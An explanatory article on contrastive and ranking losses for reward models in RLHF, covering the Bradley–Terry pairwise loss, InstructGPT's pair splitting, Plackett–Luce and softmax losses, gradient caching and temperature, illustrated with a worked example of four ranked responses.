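# Contrastive Losses for Reward Models Trained on Ranked Human Preferences

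## How a reward model learns from ranked responses

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score, meant to track human preference. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other large language models. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but people can rank several answers to the same prompt from best to worst. After training on many such rankings, the network can score answers no person has read. Developers then train the language model further so that its answers score higher. What the reward model learns from a ranking depends on the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. Several losses can be used to learn from rankings, and researchers call many of them "contrastive".

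### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides it into three steps: training a language model to follow instructions, collecting human preference data for a reward model, and optimizing the language model against that reward model.

The best-known early example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with the help of about 40 contractors (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the models' responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward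 model on the rankings. The last step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The language model wrote a response to each prompt, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changed the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the system being trained, here the language model.) The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

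During the PPO step the language model does not simply chase the score. The reward for a response y to a prompt x is

score(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π is the language model under training, π₀ is the supervised model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second term grows when π makes a response much more likely than π₀ did. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the reason for it: the reward model is only a stand-in fitted to a finite set of comparisons, and without a penalty the optimization can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit its errors. Mistakes in the reward model therefore carry over into the finished system, which is why the choice of loss matters beyond the reward model itself.

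RLHF is now one part of a longer training sequence. Developers also apply reinforcement learning to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where they don't need a learned reward model. According to Lambert, RLHF mainly helps with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

### From a language model to a score

A reward model usually starts life as a language model. A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, reads a text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and computes a long vector of numbers at each position, the hidden state. Its last layer, the unembedding layer, converts a hidden state into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and these numbers give the probabilities of the next token. To make a reward model, Ouyang and colleagues removed the unembedding layer from their supervised model and trained what remained to output a single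 number. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) spells out the usual replacement, a linear layer that produces the score at the last token. If h is the hidden state there, the score is

r(x, y) = w · h + b

with w a learned vector and b a learned constant. The last token is the natural place to read the score because, in a model that works from left to right, only the final position has the entire prompt and response behind it.

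The reward model scores one response at a time. Only the loss compares responses, by checking the scores of two or more against the labeller's ranking. Scoring responses separately is convenient for PPO, which needs a score for a single new response.

Reward models can be much smaller than the language models they help train. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models of 6 billion parameters throughout, partly to save computation and partly because training at 175 billion parameters could be unstable. Reward models also overfit quickly, and according to Lambert the most common practice is to go through the data only once.

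### The pairwise loss

Labellers supply an order and the network produces numbers, so training needs a rule that connects the two. One could ask people for numbers directly, but a rater who cannot say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 can often say with confidence which of two answers is better, as Zhao points out. The usual rule comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item i a hidden strength p(i), greater than zero, and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at

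P(i over j) = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j))

An item three times as strong as its rival wins three comparisons in four. A neural network's output can be negative, so it is easier to write each strength as an exponential, p(i) = exp(r(i)), where r(i) can be any number at all. This gives

P(i over j) = exp(r(i)) / (exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j)))

The right-hand side is a softmax over two items. A softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Now divide the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(i)):

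P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j)))) = σ(r(i) − r(j))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The sigmoid of the difference between two scores equals a softmax over those scores, so we can extend the pairwise loss to longer lists just by adding terms to the softmax's denominator.

To fit the reward model, one chooses its parameters so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. That amounts to minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability of each choice. For a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the pairwise loss is

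loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

averaged over all the comparisons in the data. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for reward modelling with pairwise data. Statisticians will recognize logistic regression on score differences, and *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) notes that work on learning to rank uses the same formula as a pairwise logistic objective, often with no mention of Bradley and Terry.

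If Δ is the preferred response's score minus the other's, the derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)). Its magnitude is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong ordering, which is about 0.12 at Δ = 2, 0.5 at Δ = 0 and about 0.88 at Δ = −2. Pairs in the wrong order therefore have the most effect on training, and pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin have almost none. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) makes the same observation about this loss when it is applied to recorded sequences of decisions instead of texts. This behaviour is useful when the labels are right, but a mislabelled pair is likely to be among those with the most effect.

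### What the scores mean

Since the loss contains only differences, adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. Replace r(x, y) by r(x, y) + c(x), where c(x) can be any number that depends on the prompt alone. Then

(r(x, y⁺) + c(x)) − (r(x, y⁻) + c(x)) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

and every probability stays as it was. The same goes for a softmax over any number of responses, where a factor exp(c(x)) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator and cancels.

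So a score of 3 does not by itself show that a response is good, or that it is as good as a response scoring 3 on another prompt. Before starting PPO, Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. Zhao concludes that a reward model's raw score should not be read as an absolute measure of quality, and that the model should be judged by its preference accuracy, its calibration and its effect on the language model. Preference accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher.

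Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller prefers the first to the second, so a difference of 1 corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1. Doubling every score would change a predicted 73% preference to 88%, so the labels fix the spread of the scores but not their zero point.

All this assumes that the Bradley–Terry model fits the data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the model assumes that preferences are transitive, that a single score for each response captures them, that only the difference between two scores matters, and that comparisons are independent and unaffected by who labelled them. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions. For example, suppose labellers prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P, each two-thirds of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If the three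 pairs are equally common, the loss is smallest when all three responses have the same score, and the model then predicts an even split for every pair.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly if, for a given prompt, the winning response comes from one distribution and the losing response comes independently from another. The correct score is then the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the winners' distribution to its probability under the losers'. Developers can create this condition deliberately by pairing a strong generator with a weak one. When the model does not hold, minimizing the pairwise loss still gives the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, as measured by KL divergence (a measure of the gap between distributions). Pairs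 that occur more often count for more in this fit, so the choice of which responses to compare affects where the errors fall.

### Contrastive learning and the word "contrastive"

Contrastive learning is an older and broader idea than reward modelling. It trains a network to tell a matching item, the positive, from items that do not match, the negatives. Its most widely used loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced for learning from unlabelled speech, images and text. Their network summarizes, for example, the past of a speech recording as a context c. It then has to pick out the true continuation x⁺ from a set of N candidates, the other N − 1 being random samples. With f(x, c) a positive number expressing how well x fits c, the loss is

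loss = −log [ f(x⁺, c) / (f(x₁, c) + … + f(x_N, c)) ]

where the sum runs over all N candidates, the positive among them. This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for picking the positive correctly. Van den Oord and colleagues proved that the best possible f is proportional to how likely x is in the context c divided by how likely it is in general, whatever the number of negatives. The name refers to noise-contrastive estimation, an earlier statistical method that fits a model by telling data from noise. The negatives also rule out a lazy solution: *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019) observes that a network trained merely to minimize squared prediction error could represent every image patch by the same constant vector.

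With f = exp(r) and N = 2, InfoNCE becomes the pairwise loss. In *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) reach the same result by starting from an estimate of mutual information and reducing it to one positive and one negative. The ratio that InfoNCE estimates also resembles the ratio of winners to losers in the analysis by Pukdee and colleagues. But the original InfoNCE draws its negatives at random, whereas the negative in a preference pair is a response to the same prompt that somebody read and judged to be worse, though it may still be a good answer.

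The choice of negatives matters even in the original setting. In experiments by van den Oord and colleagues, a simple classifier on the learned features identified speech sounds with 65.2% accuracy when negatives came from the same recording, but 57.3% when they came only from other recordings, by a mix of speakers. A plausible reason is that the model can use a change of voice to rule out negatives from other recordings. Responses to one prompt are more like negatives from the same recording, since they share a topic and often a style.

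This overlap may explain why writers on reward models use "contrastive" in several senses. In the loosest sense, it covers any loss that compares a preferred response with a rejected one. Lambert describes the ordinary reward model loss this way and extends the word to comparisons among N responses. Nearly every reward model is contrastive in this sense, so the word does not single out a method.

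Other authors reserve the word "contrastive" for a softmax over many responses. *LLaVE* (2025), a paper on models that embed images and text, extends the Bradley–Terry model from one rival to N and notes that the result is essentially InfoNCE. Applied to a reward model, this gives the one-against-the-rest loss, which is the negative log of the softmax probability of the preferred response among all the candidates. This loss uses only the top of a ranking, whereas the Plackett–Luce loss uses the full order by applying a softmax repeatedly down the list.

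A contrastive loss can also act on the reward model's hidden states, while the usual preference loss acts on the scores. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) adds β times a contrastive loss to the preference loss (this β is separate from the one in PPO) because the model's representations of preferred and rejected responses overlapped heavily. One of the two methods it tries, SimCSE, comes from research on sentence embeddings and treats two slightly perturbed encodings of the same text as the matching pair.

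Finally, comparison can serve as pre-training, before the reward model is trained on any human rankings. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) treats the reward model as a network that tells policies apart and measures how much they differ, a method it calls POLAR. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use "contrastive rewards" in a different sense, for the average score of some baseline responses to the same prompt, which they subtract from the reward during PPO.

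A report that a contrastive loss improved a reward model can refer to a change in how scores enter the loss, an extra term on the hidden states, or a new training stage, and evidence that one of these helps is not evidence that the others do.

### Four responses as an example

Take one prompt and four responses, which a labeller has ranked A, B, C, D from best to worst. Partway through training, the reward model gives them these scores:

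| Response | Labeller's place | Current score | Place by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 4 | −1 | 4 |

The model ranks C and D correctly but wrongly puts B above A. This makes B a hard negative for A, meaning a worse response that the model currently scores close to or above the better one.

The pairwise loss for A against B depends only on the difference between their scores, 1 − 2 = −1. The model gives A, the labeller's choice, a probability of σ(−1) ≈ 0.269. The two-way softmax gives the same value: exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(2)) = 2.72 / 10.11 ≈ 0.269. Using natural logarithms, the loss is −log 0.269 ≈ 1.31. It would be log 2 ≈ 0.69 if the scores were equal and 0.31 if they were swapped. Adding 10 to all four scores would leave the loss at 1.31.

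## Splitting a ranking into pairs

The pairwise loss takes two responses at a time, so the simplest way to use a longer ranking is to split it into all the pairs it implies. A ranking of K responses gives K(K−1)/2 pairs. Statisticians call this method rank-breaking, and its best-known use in reward modelling is in InstructGPT.

### InstructGPT's reward model

OpenAI's earlier reward model for text summaries learned from comparisons of two outputs. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues switched to rankings of four to nine responses to collect comparisons faster. Four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so the 33,207 training prompts yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties.

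For a prompt x with K ranked responses, the loss is

loss(x) = −[1 / (K(K−1)/2)] · Σ log σ( r(x, yᵢ) − r(x, yⱼ) )

where the sum runs over all pairs in which the labeller placed yᵢ above yⱼ. This is the average pairwise loss for that prompt, and training minimizes its average over prompts. In the InstructGPT paper the formula has an expectation over comparisons where the sum stands here, which, read literally, would divide by the number of pairs twice. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024), which applies the same loss directly to language models, writes out the sum.

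The final reward model started from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public datasets for tasks such as question answering. Ouyang and colleagues say they made this choice mostly for historical reasons, and they found similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from their supervised model. Each training batch held 64 prompts with all their responses, or up to 64 × 36 = 2,304 comparisons. One pass over the data takes about 519 updates.

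To test how well such reward models generalise to new labellers, the researchers split their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted preferences with 72.4% accuracy for labellers in the training data and 69.6% for the group left out. The labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller would have.

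### The six pairs of the example

In the running example, the labeller's order is A, B, C, D and the current scores are 1, 2, 0 and −1. Splitting the ranking gives six pairs. The last column of the table is the size of each pair's gradient, 1 − σ(Δ).

| Pair (better, worse) | Score difference | Loss | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| A, C | 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| A, D | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
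| B, C | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| B, D | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C, D | 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The losses add up to about 2.24, and their mean is about 0.37. The one pair in the wrong order, A and B, accounts for nearly three-fifths of the total.

Each pair raises the score of its better response and lowers the score of its worse one by the same amount. A is the better response in all three of its pairs, so it receives upward pushes of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12, for a total of 1.12. B receives a downward push of 0.73 from its pair with A and small upward pushes from its pairs with C and D, for a net push of 0.56 down. C receives 0.27 down from its pair with A and 0.27 up from its pair with D, which cancel, leaving 0.12 down from its pair with B. D receives a net push of 0.44 down. The four net pushes sum to zero, as they must for a loss that depends only on score differences. Training moves each score against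 its gradient, so dividing the net pushes by the six pairs and reversing their signs gives the gradient of the averaged loss, which is −0.187 for A, +0.094 for B, +0.020 for C and +0.073 for D.

A developer could also keep only some of the pairs. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* compares the all-pairs loss with two alternatives that take less compute. Keeping only the best and worst responses, here A and D, would give a loss of 0.13. The model would learn almost nothing from this prompt, because the pair it ranks wrongly is A and B. Pairing the best response with each of the others would include that pair but leave out the order among B, C and D.

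### Why shuffled pairs caused overfitting

When Ouyang and colleagues pooled the pairs from all the rankings, shuffled them and trained on each pair as a separate example, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. They attribute this to the high correlation between pairs from the same ranking. Each response in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs, so one pass through the shuffled data can use its text for eight separate updates. In that respect a single pass resembles eight passes, and the reward model also overfitted quickly when they trained it for several ordinary passes.

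A large network can lower its loss on a text it has already seen by memorizing that text, which doesn't improve its scores on new responses. The later pairs also add less information than their number suggests, because after updates on "A over B" and "B over C", the model will often already rank A over C.

The remedy was to treat all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element. The network scores the K responses with the same parameters, and the training program sums the gradients from all the pairs and updates the parameters once. Grouping changes when the updates happen but not the pairs or their losses. Each response affects one update per pass through the data instead of up to K−1.

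With this change the model no longer overfitted in one pass, and Ouyang and colleagues report "much improved" validation accuracy and log loss. Their validation prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data, so familiarity with those customers doesn't explain the improvement. But they give no figures for the comparison. If the shuffled run also used small batches of pairs, it made many more updates per pass than the grouped run, which could explain part of the difference.

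Later results on repeated data are mixed. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, describes a catastrophic collapse in reward model performance on a second pass over the same data, which it attributes to memorization. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a study based on a reward model test set, found that training for more than one pass sometimes helps. Eight of its eighteen best models had trained for two passes. The risk from repetition evidently varies with the data and the training set-up, so the harm from shuffling pairs probably does too.

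There is another argument for using a prompt's pairs together. Suppose that, instead of averaging, one drew a single random pair from each ranking. In the example, the gradient on A's score would be −0.73, −0.27 or −0.12 if the draw included A, and zero in the other half of cases. The average over all six pairs is always −0.187. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*, make this precise for language models trained directly on preferences. Let g be the gradient from one random pair, ḡ the average over all the pairs of the same prompt, and μ the mean that they share. Then

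E‖g − μ‖² = E‖ḡ − μ‖² + E‖g − ḡ‖²

The last term cannot be negative, so averaging over all the pairs never makes the gradient noisier and usually makes it less noisy. Their proof is for pairs of one good and one bad response, but it doesn't depend on that, so it also holds for the pairs of a ranking.

### Counting the computation

Grouping also takes much less computation. Training on each pair separately requires the network to score two responses per pair, or K(K−1) scorings for the whole ranking. Grouped training scores each of the K responses once and reuses that score in every pair that includes it.

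| Responses ranked | Pairs | Scorings with separate pairs | Scorings with grouped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| 8 | 28 | 56 | 8 |
| 9 | 36 | 72 | 9 |

Scoring each of the K responses once, instead of once for every pair it appears in, reduces the number of forward passes by a factor of K−1. The number of pairs still grows with the square of K, but each pair now requires only one subtraction and one log-sigmoid, which is negligible compared with the billions of operations a 6-billion-parameter network needs for a single token.

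All K responses also share a prompt, and a simple implementation processes it K times. *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing* (2024) puts the preferred and rejected responses in one sequence after a single copy of the prompt, which made training up to 1.5 times faster on data with long sequences and relatively long prompts. This would have helped InstructGPT little, since half of its reward model prompts had 64 tokens or fewer.

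Meta did something similar for its Llama 3 reward model, which learned from two or three ranked responses per prompt. Meta put each prompt and all its responses in one row, with the responses in random order. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes this as an approximation to scoring the responses separately and reports that it made training more efficient with no loss of accuracy.

*You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with a reward model for prompts that contain images or video. The model scores all the candidates in one forward pass, which made scoring up to 3.9 times faster with four candidates. The saving is large because an image or video often takes up most of the sequence. The drawback is that a response's score can depend on the responses placed before it.

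### The memory problem

Grouping saves computation but can need more memory. A training program stores intermediate results (activations) as it runs the network forward, then uses them to compute gradients. The gradient for A depends on the scores of B, C and D, so a simple implementation keeps the activations of all K responses until it has computed the loss. InstructGPT allowed up to about 2,000 tokens for a prompt and response together, so a ranking of nine could require activations for about 18,000 tokens at once, compared with 4,000 for a single pair. Programs often save memory by splitting a batch into smaller pieces and adding up their gradients. This works when each prompt's responses stay together, but it can't be directly used to split the responses to one prompt.

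There is a way around this. Write θ for the network's parameters and rᵢ for the score of response i. By the chain rule,

∂loss/∂θ = Σᵢ (∂loss/∂rᵢ) · (∂rᵢ/∂θ)

All the comparisons that involve response i enter through one number, ∂loss/∂rᵢ, and calculating that number takes only the K scores. So the program can first score every response without storing activations and work out the K numbers. In the example they are −0.187, +0.094, +0.020 and +0.073. It then treats them as constants and minimizes

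−0.187 · r(A) + 0.094 · r(B) + 0.020 · r(C) + 0.073 · r(D)

Each term involves a single response, so the program can run the forward and backward passes for A, discard its activations, and move on to B, adding up the gradients. The total is the gradient of the original loss, and memory use hardly grows with K. This method requires an extra forward pass for each response.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues introduced this technique, called gradient caching, in *Scaling Deep Contrastive Learning Batch Size under Memory Limited Setup* (2021) for contrastive training of text encoders. Training took about 20% longer with it. On a consumer graphics card with room for only 8 examples, they trained with batches of 128 and matched the retrieval accuracy of a model that had originally needed eight GPUs.

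Leng and colleagues applied the idea to groups of responses and compared three ways of computing the same all-pairs loss on one 80-gigabyte GPU. Processing the whole group at once often exhausted the memory when groups were large or responses were long. Processing the pairs one after another kept memory stable but was slow, because the network had to process each response many times. Processing one response at a time with precomputed coefficients kept memory nearly constant and added a modest delay. They trained language models directly, but training a reward model uses memory and computation in the same way. Memory is therefore a weak reason to go back to separate pairs, provided grouping is implemented carefully.

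### The weight on each prompt

The factor 1/(K(K−1)/2) matters because K varies from prompt to prompt. Without it, a ranking of nine responses would contribute 36 pair losses and a ranking of four only 6, so the longer ranking would count six times as much despite having just over twice as many responses. According to Lambert, the factor keeps prompts with more responses from dominating the loss simply because they generate more pairs.

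If every prompt had the same number of responses, the factor would only rescale the loss. That would make little difference with Adam, the optimizer used for InstructGPT, because Adam divides its steps by the typical size of recent gradients.

If every prompt has equal weight, a pair from a ranking of nine responses counts one-sixth as much as a pair from a ranking of four, even though the longer ranking contains more information about the labeller's preferences. Dividing by K−1 instead would be a compromise. Every response would have the same total weight across its pairs, and a ranking of nine would count 2.25 times as much as a ranking of four.

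### Treating the pairs as independent

Splitting a ranking into pairs preserves the order, since one can rebuild the ranking from its pairs, but it discards the fact that the pairs came from one judgement. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) defines rank-breaking as converting a ranking into pairs and then applying a method for paired comparisons as if each pair were independent.

In the example, the six comparisons between four responses have 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of answers, but only 4! = 24 of these correspond to an order. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A labeller who sorts the responses can never produce a cycle, but a model of six independent comparisons gives those 40 outcomes a combined probability of about 28% with the current scores.

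Treating the pairs as independent also overstates the amount of evidence. Nine responses form 36 pairs, and 36 independent yes-or-no answers can carry up to 36 bits, while a ranking of nine responses can carry at most log₂(9!) ≈ 18.5 bits. Errors are also correlated across pairs, because a labeller who misreads one response and ranks it far too high may get most of its K−1 pairs wrong. Averaging the loss over the prompt's pairs limits the weight of such a ranking in training, but its errors still all favour the misread response.

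Using only pairs that do not overlap, such as A with B and C with D, avoids this problem. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) shows that randomly chosen pairs of this kind are independent if the rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model. When it uses all the pairs instead, it states that "we pretend" they are independent. Avoiding overlap discards most of the pairs, keeping two of the six in the example and four of the 36 in a ranking of nine. For complete rankings, treating all the pairs as independent seems to do little harm to the estimated scores, since *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* found that simple rank-breaking performs about as well as a method that models the whole ranking.

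## Losses that score the whole ranking at once

Splitting a ranking into pairs gives some probability to sets of pairwise preferences that no ranking could produce. A loss can avoid this by assigning a probability to the whole order. The usual method treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeller picks the best response, sets it aside, and repeats this with the rest until one is left.

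### The Plackett–Luce loss

The model takes its name from the psychologist Duncan Luce, who published a theory of choice in 1959, and the statistician Robin Plackett, who wrote about rankings in 1975. Number the responses so that y₁ is the labeller's favourite and y_K the last, and write r₁, …, r_K for their scores. The probability that the labeller picks y₁ from the full list is a softmax:

P(y₁ first) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + … + exp(r_K))

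With y₁ out of the way, the same rule applies to the shorter list:

P(y₂ next) = exp(r₂) / (exp(r₂) + … + exp(r_K))

The probability of the whole ranking is the product of all these choices. The last response is the only one left when its turn comes, so its factor is 1 and the product can stop at K−1. Taking the negative logarithm gives the Plackett–Luce loss:

loss = Σₖ [ log( exp(rₖ) + exp(rₖ₊₁) + … + exp(r_K) ) − rₖ ], for k = 1 to K−1

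The formula doesn't require the labeller to work from the top down. *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026), a paper on combining several imperfect reward models, restates a known result: adding independent noise from a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) to each score and sorting the results produces orders with exactly the Plackett–Luce probabilities. Whether A's noisy score beats B's doesn't depend on C or D, so every pair inside a Plackett–Luce ranking follows the Bradley–Terry model.

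The Plackett–Luce loss takes about as much computation as grouped pairs. The network scores each response once, and the program can compute the denominators from the bottom of the list up, with one addition per response. Since the loss depends on the network only through the K scores, gradient caching works here too.

### The one-against-the-rest loss

Keeping only the first choice gives the one-against-the-rest loss:

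loss = log( exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_K) ) − r₁ = log( 1 + exp(r₂ − r₁) + … + exp(r_K − r₁) )

This loss needs the labeller to say only which response is best. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of RLHF for text, had labellers pick the best of four responses, partly because judging more responses per prompt makes better use of the effort of reading it.

The connection with InfoNCE extends to the full ranking. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy on rankings without a reward model. The paper notes that its Plackett–Luce loss differs from the InfoNCE objective only in summing over the places in the ranking. Each response in turn is the positive, and all the responses ranked below it are negatives.

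With K = 2 there is only one choice to make, so the two losses coincide:

loss = log( 1 + exp(r₂ − r₁) ) = −log σ(r₁ − r₂)

With two responses, the softmax loss equals the pairwise loss, but for longer lists they differ. Splitting the list into pairs gives the best response a separate loss of log(1 + exp(rⱼ − r₁)) for each rival j, and the sum of these losses is the logarithm of the product of the terms 1 + exp(rⱼ − r₁). Expanding that product gives 1 plus all the exponentials, as in the softmax loss, plus further positive terms. The summed pairwise losses are therefore always larger than the softmax loss for the same scores when K is 3 or more.

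### The gradient on each score

Let pⱼ be the softmax probability of response j in the first choice. Differentiating log(exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_K)) with respect to rⱼ gives exp(rⱼ) divided by the sum, which is pⱼ. The term −r₁ contributes −1 for the preferred response alone. For the one-against-the-rest loss, therefore,

∂loss/∂r₁ = −(1 − p₁)
∂loss/∂rⱼ = pⱼ for every other response

Gradient descent raises the preferred response's score in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers each rival's score in proportion to that rival's probability. The increase equals the sum of the decreases.

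In the Plackett–Luce loss, a response takes part in every choice up to and including the one it wins. Write pₖ(i) for the probability of response i when the responses from place k downwards remain. Adding up the choices gives

∂loss/∂rᵢ = p₁(i) + p₂(i) + … + pᵢ(i) − 1

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, derive this formula for a reward model that writes out its reasoning before scoring. Their version has the opposite sign because they maximize the likelihood. They describe the formula as correcting each score in proportion to the model's remaining uncertainty about that response's rank. Once the model ranks a response correctly by wide margins on both sides, the gradient on its score vanishes.

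### The example as three choices

In the running example, the labeller ranks A, B, C, D in that order, and their current scores are 1, 2, 0 and −1. The exponentials of these scores are about 2.72, 7.39, 1 and 0.37, which sum to 11.48. The labeller first chooses A from all four, then B from the remaining three, then C over D.

| Choice | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A from A, B, C, D | 2.72 / 11.48 ≈ 0.237 | 1.44 |
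| B from B, C, D | 7.39 / 8.76 ≈ 0.844 | 0.17 |
| C from C, D | 1 / 1.37 ≈ 0.731 | 0.31 |
| Whole ranking | 0.146 | 1.92 |

The one-against-the-rest loss is 1.44, compared with 1.75 for the sum of A's three pairwise losses. The Plackett–Luce loss is 1.92, compared with 2.24 for the sum over all six pairs. The Plackett–Luce model gives the labeller's order a probability of 14.6%. Treating the six pairs as independent would give it 10.6%, because cyclic outcomes would take up 28% of the probability.

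A model that gave all four responses the same score would have a loss of log 24 ≈ 3.18, since all 24 orders would be equally likely. A trained model's loss is often not far from the one in the example. Lee and colleagues used an ordinary reward model as a baseline, and its average loss was 1.99 on held-out rankings from UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses per prompt. Where responses tie, Lee and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the orders the labels allow, which lowers the average loss.

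The next table shows the pushes on each score, with a plus sign for upward pushes.

| Source of the push | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing A from four | +0.763 | −0.644 | −0.087 | −0.032 |
| Choosing B from three | – | +0.156 | −0.114 | −0.042 |
| Choosing C over D | – | – | +0.269 | −0.269 |
| Plackett–Luce total | +0.763 | −0.488 | +0.068 | −0.343 |
| Six pairs, summed | +1.119 | −0.565 | −0.119 | −0.436 |

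The losses even push C in opposite directions. Splitting the ranking into pairs moves C down overall. The comparison with A alone pushes it down by 0.27, because A leads C by only one point. In the softmax over four responses, B has most of the probability that A lacks, so that choice pushes C down by only 0.09. The upward push from C's win over D is then larger than the combined downward push from its two defeats, so C moves up overall.

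Like the summed pairwise loss, the Plackett–Luce loss grows with the length of the ranking, since a ranking of nine involves eight choices and a ranking of four only three. The training code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* divides the loss by the number of choices, K−1, to correct for this.

### Hard negatives

B is a hard negative for A, and it gets most of the training signal under the softmax. In the first choice, B gets 0.644 / 0.763, or about 84%, of the total downward push on A's three rivals, while C gets 11% and D gets 4%. When A is compared with each rival in a separate pair, the pushes on B, C and D are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12, so B gets only 65%.

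The difference comes from the shared denominator. In a softmax, each rival's push is proportional to the exponential of its score. B scores two points more than C, so its push is exp(2) ≈ 7.4 times as large. In a separate pair, the push is a sigmoid, which levels off at 1 once the rival is well ahead. B's push is then 0.73, only 2.7 times C's.

The push on B is slightly smaller under the softmax (0.64 against 0.73), but its share of the total is larger because the pushes on C and D shrink much more. With an optimizer such as Adam, the shares probably matter more than the absolute sizes.

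The two losses differ in this way only while some rival scores near or above the preferred response. For large negative inputs the sigmoid nearly equals the exponential, so once A is well ahead, both losses distribute the push in nearly the same way. If A scored 6 instead of 1, B would receive 84% of the push under both. A softmax therefore changes training most for prompts that the model currently ranks wrongly or ranks correctly by only a small margin.

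### Temperature

Contrastive losses usually divide the scores by a temperature τ before the softmax. Each rival's share of the downward push becomes

share of j = exp(rⱼ/τ) / Σ exp(rₘ/τ), summing over the rivals only

*Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020) derives this expression for image embeddings and shows that the shares become strictly more uneven as the temperature falls. The figures for A's three rivals are as follows.

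| Temperature | B's share | C's share | D's share | Push on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 0.2% | 1.77 |
| 1 | 84% | 11% | 4% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 63% | 23% | 14% | 0.36 |
| 5 | 45% | 30% | 25% | 0.15 |

As τ approaches zero, the loss approaches 1/τ times the amount by which the highest-scoring rival outscores the preferred response, or zero if it doesn't. Only B would then receive a push. As τ grows very large, all rivals receive the same push regardless of their scores.

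Wang and Liu trained image models at both temperature extremes. The network learned nothing useful with the zero-temperature form. The infinite-temperature form did clearly worse than an ordinary softmax, but became competitive when they used only the hardest negatives. This suggests that much of the benefit of a softmax comes from its emphasis on hard negatives.

Emphasizing the nearest negatives too much causes problems. In unlabelled images, the nearest negative is often another picture of the same kind of object, and a low temperature pushes the two apart anyway. Rankings have a similar problem. A response that scores close to the preferred one may be nearly as good, or the labeller may have put the two in the wrong order. At a temperature of 0.5, almost all of the downward push in the example would depend on whether the labeller was right about A and B.

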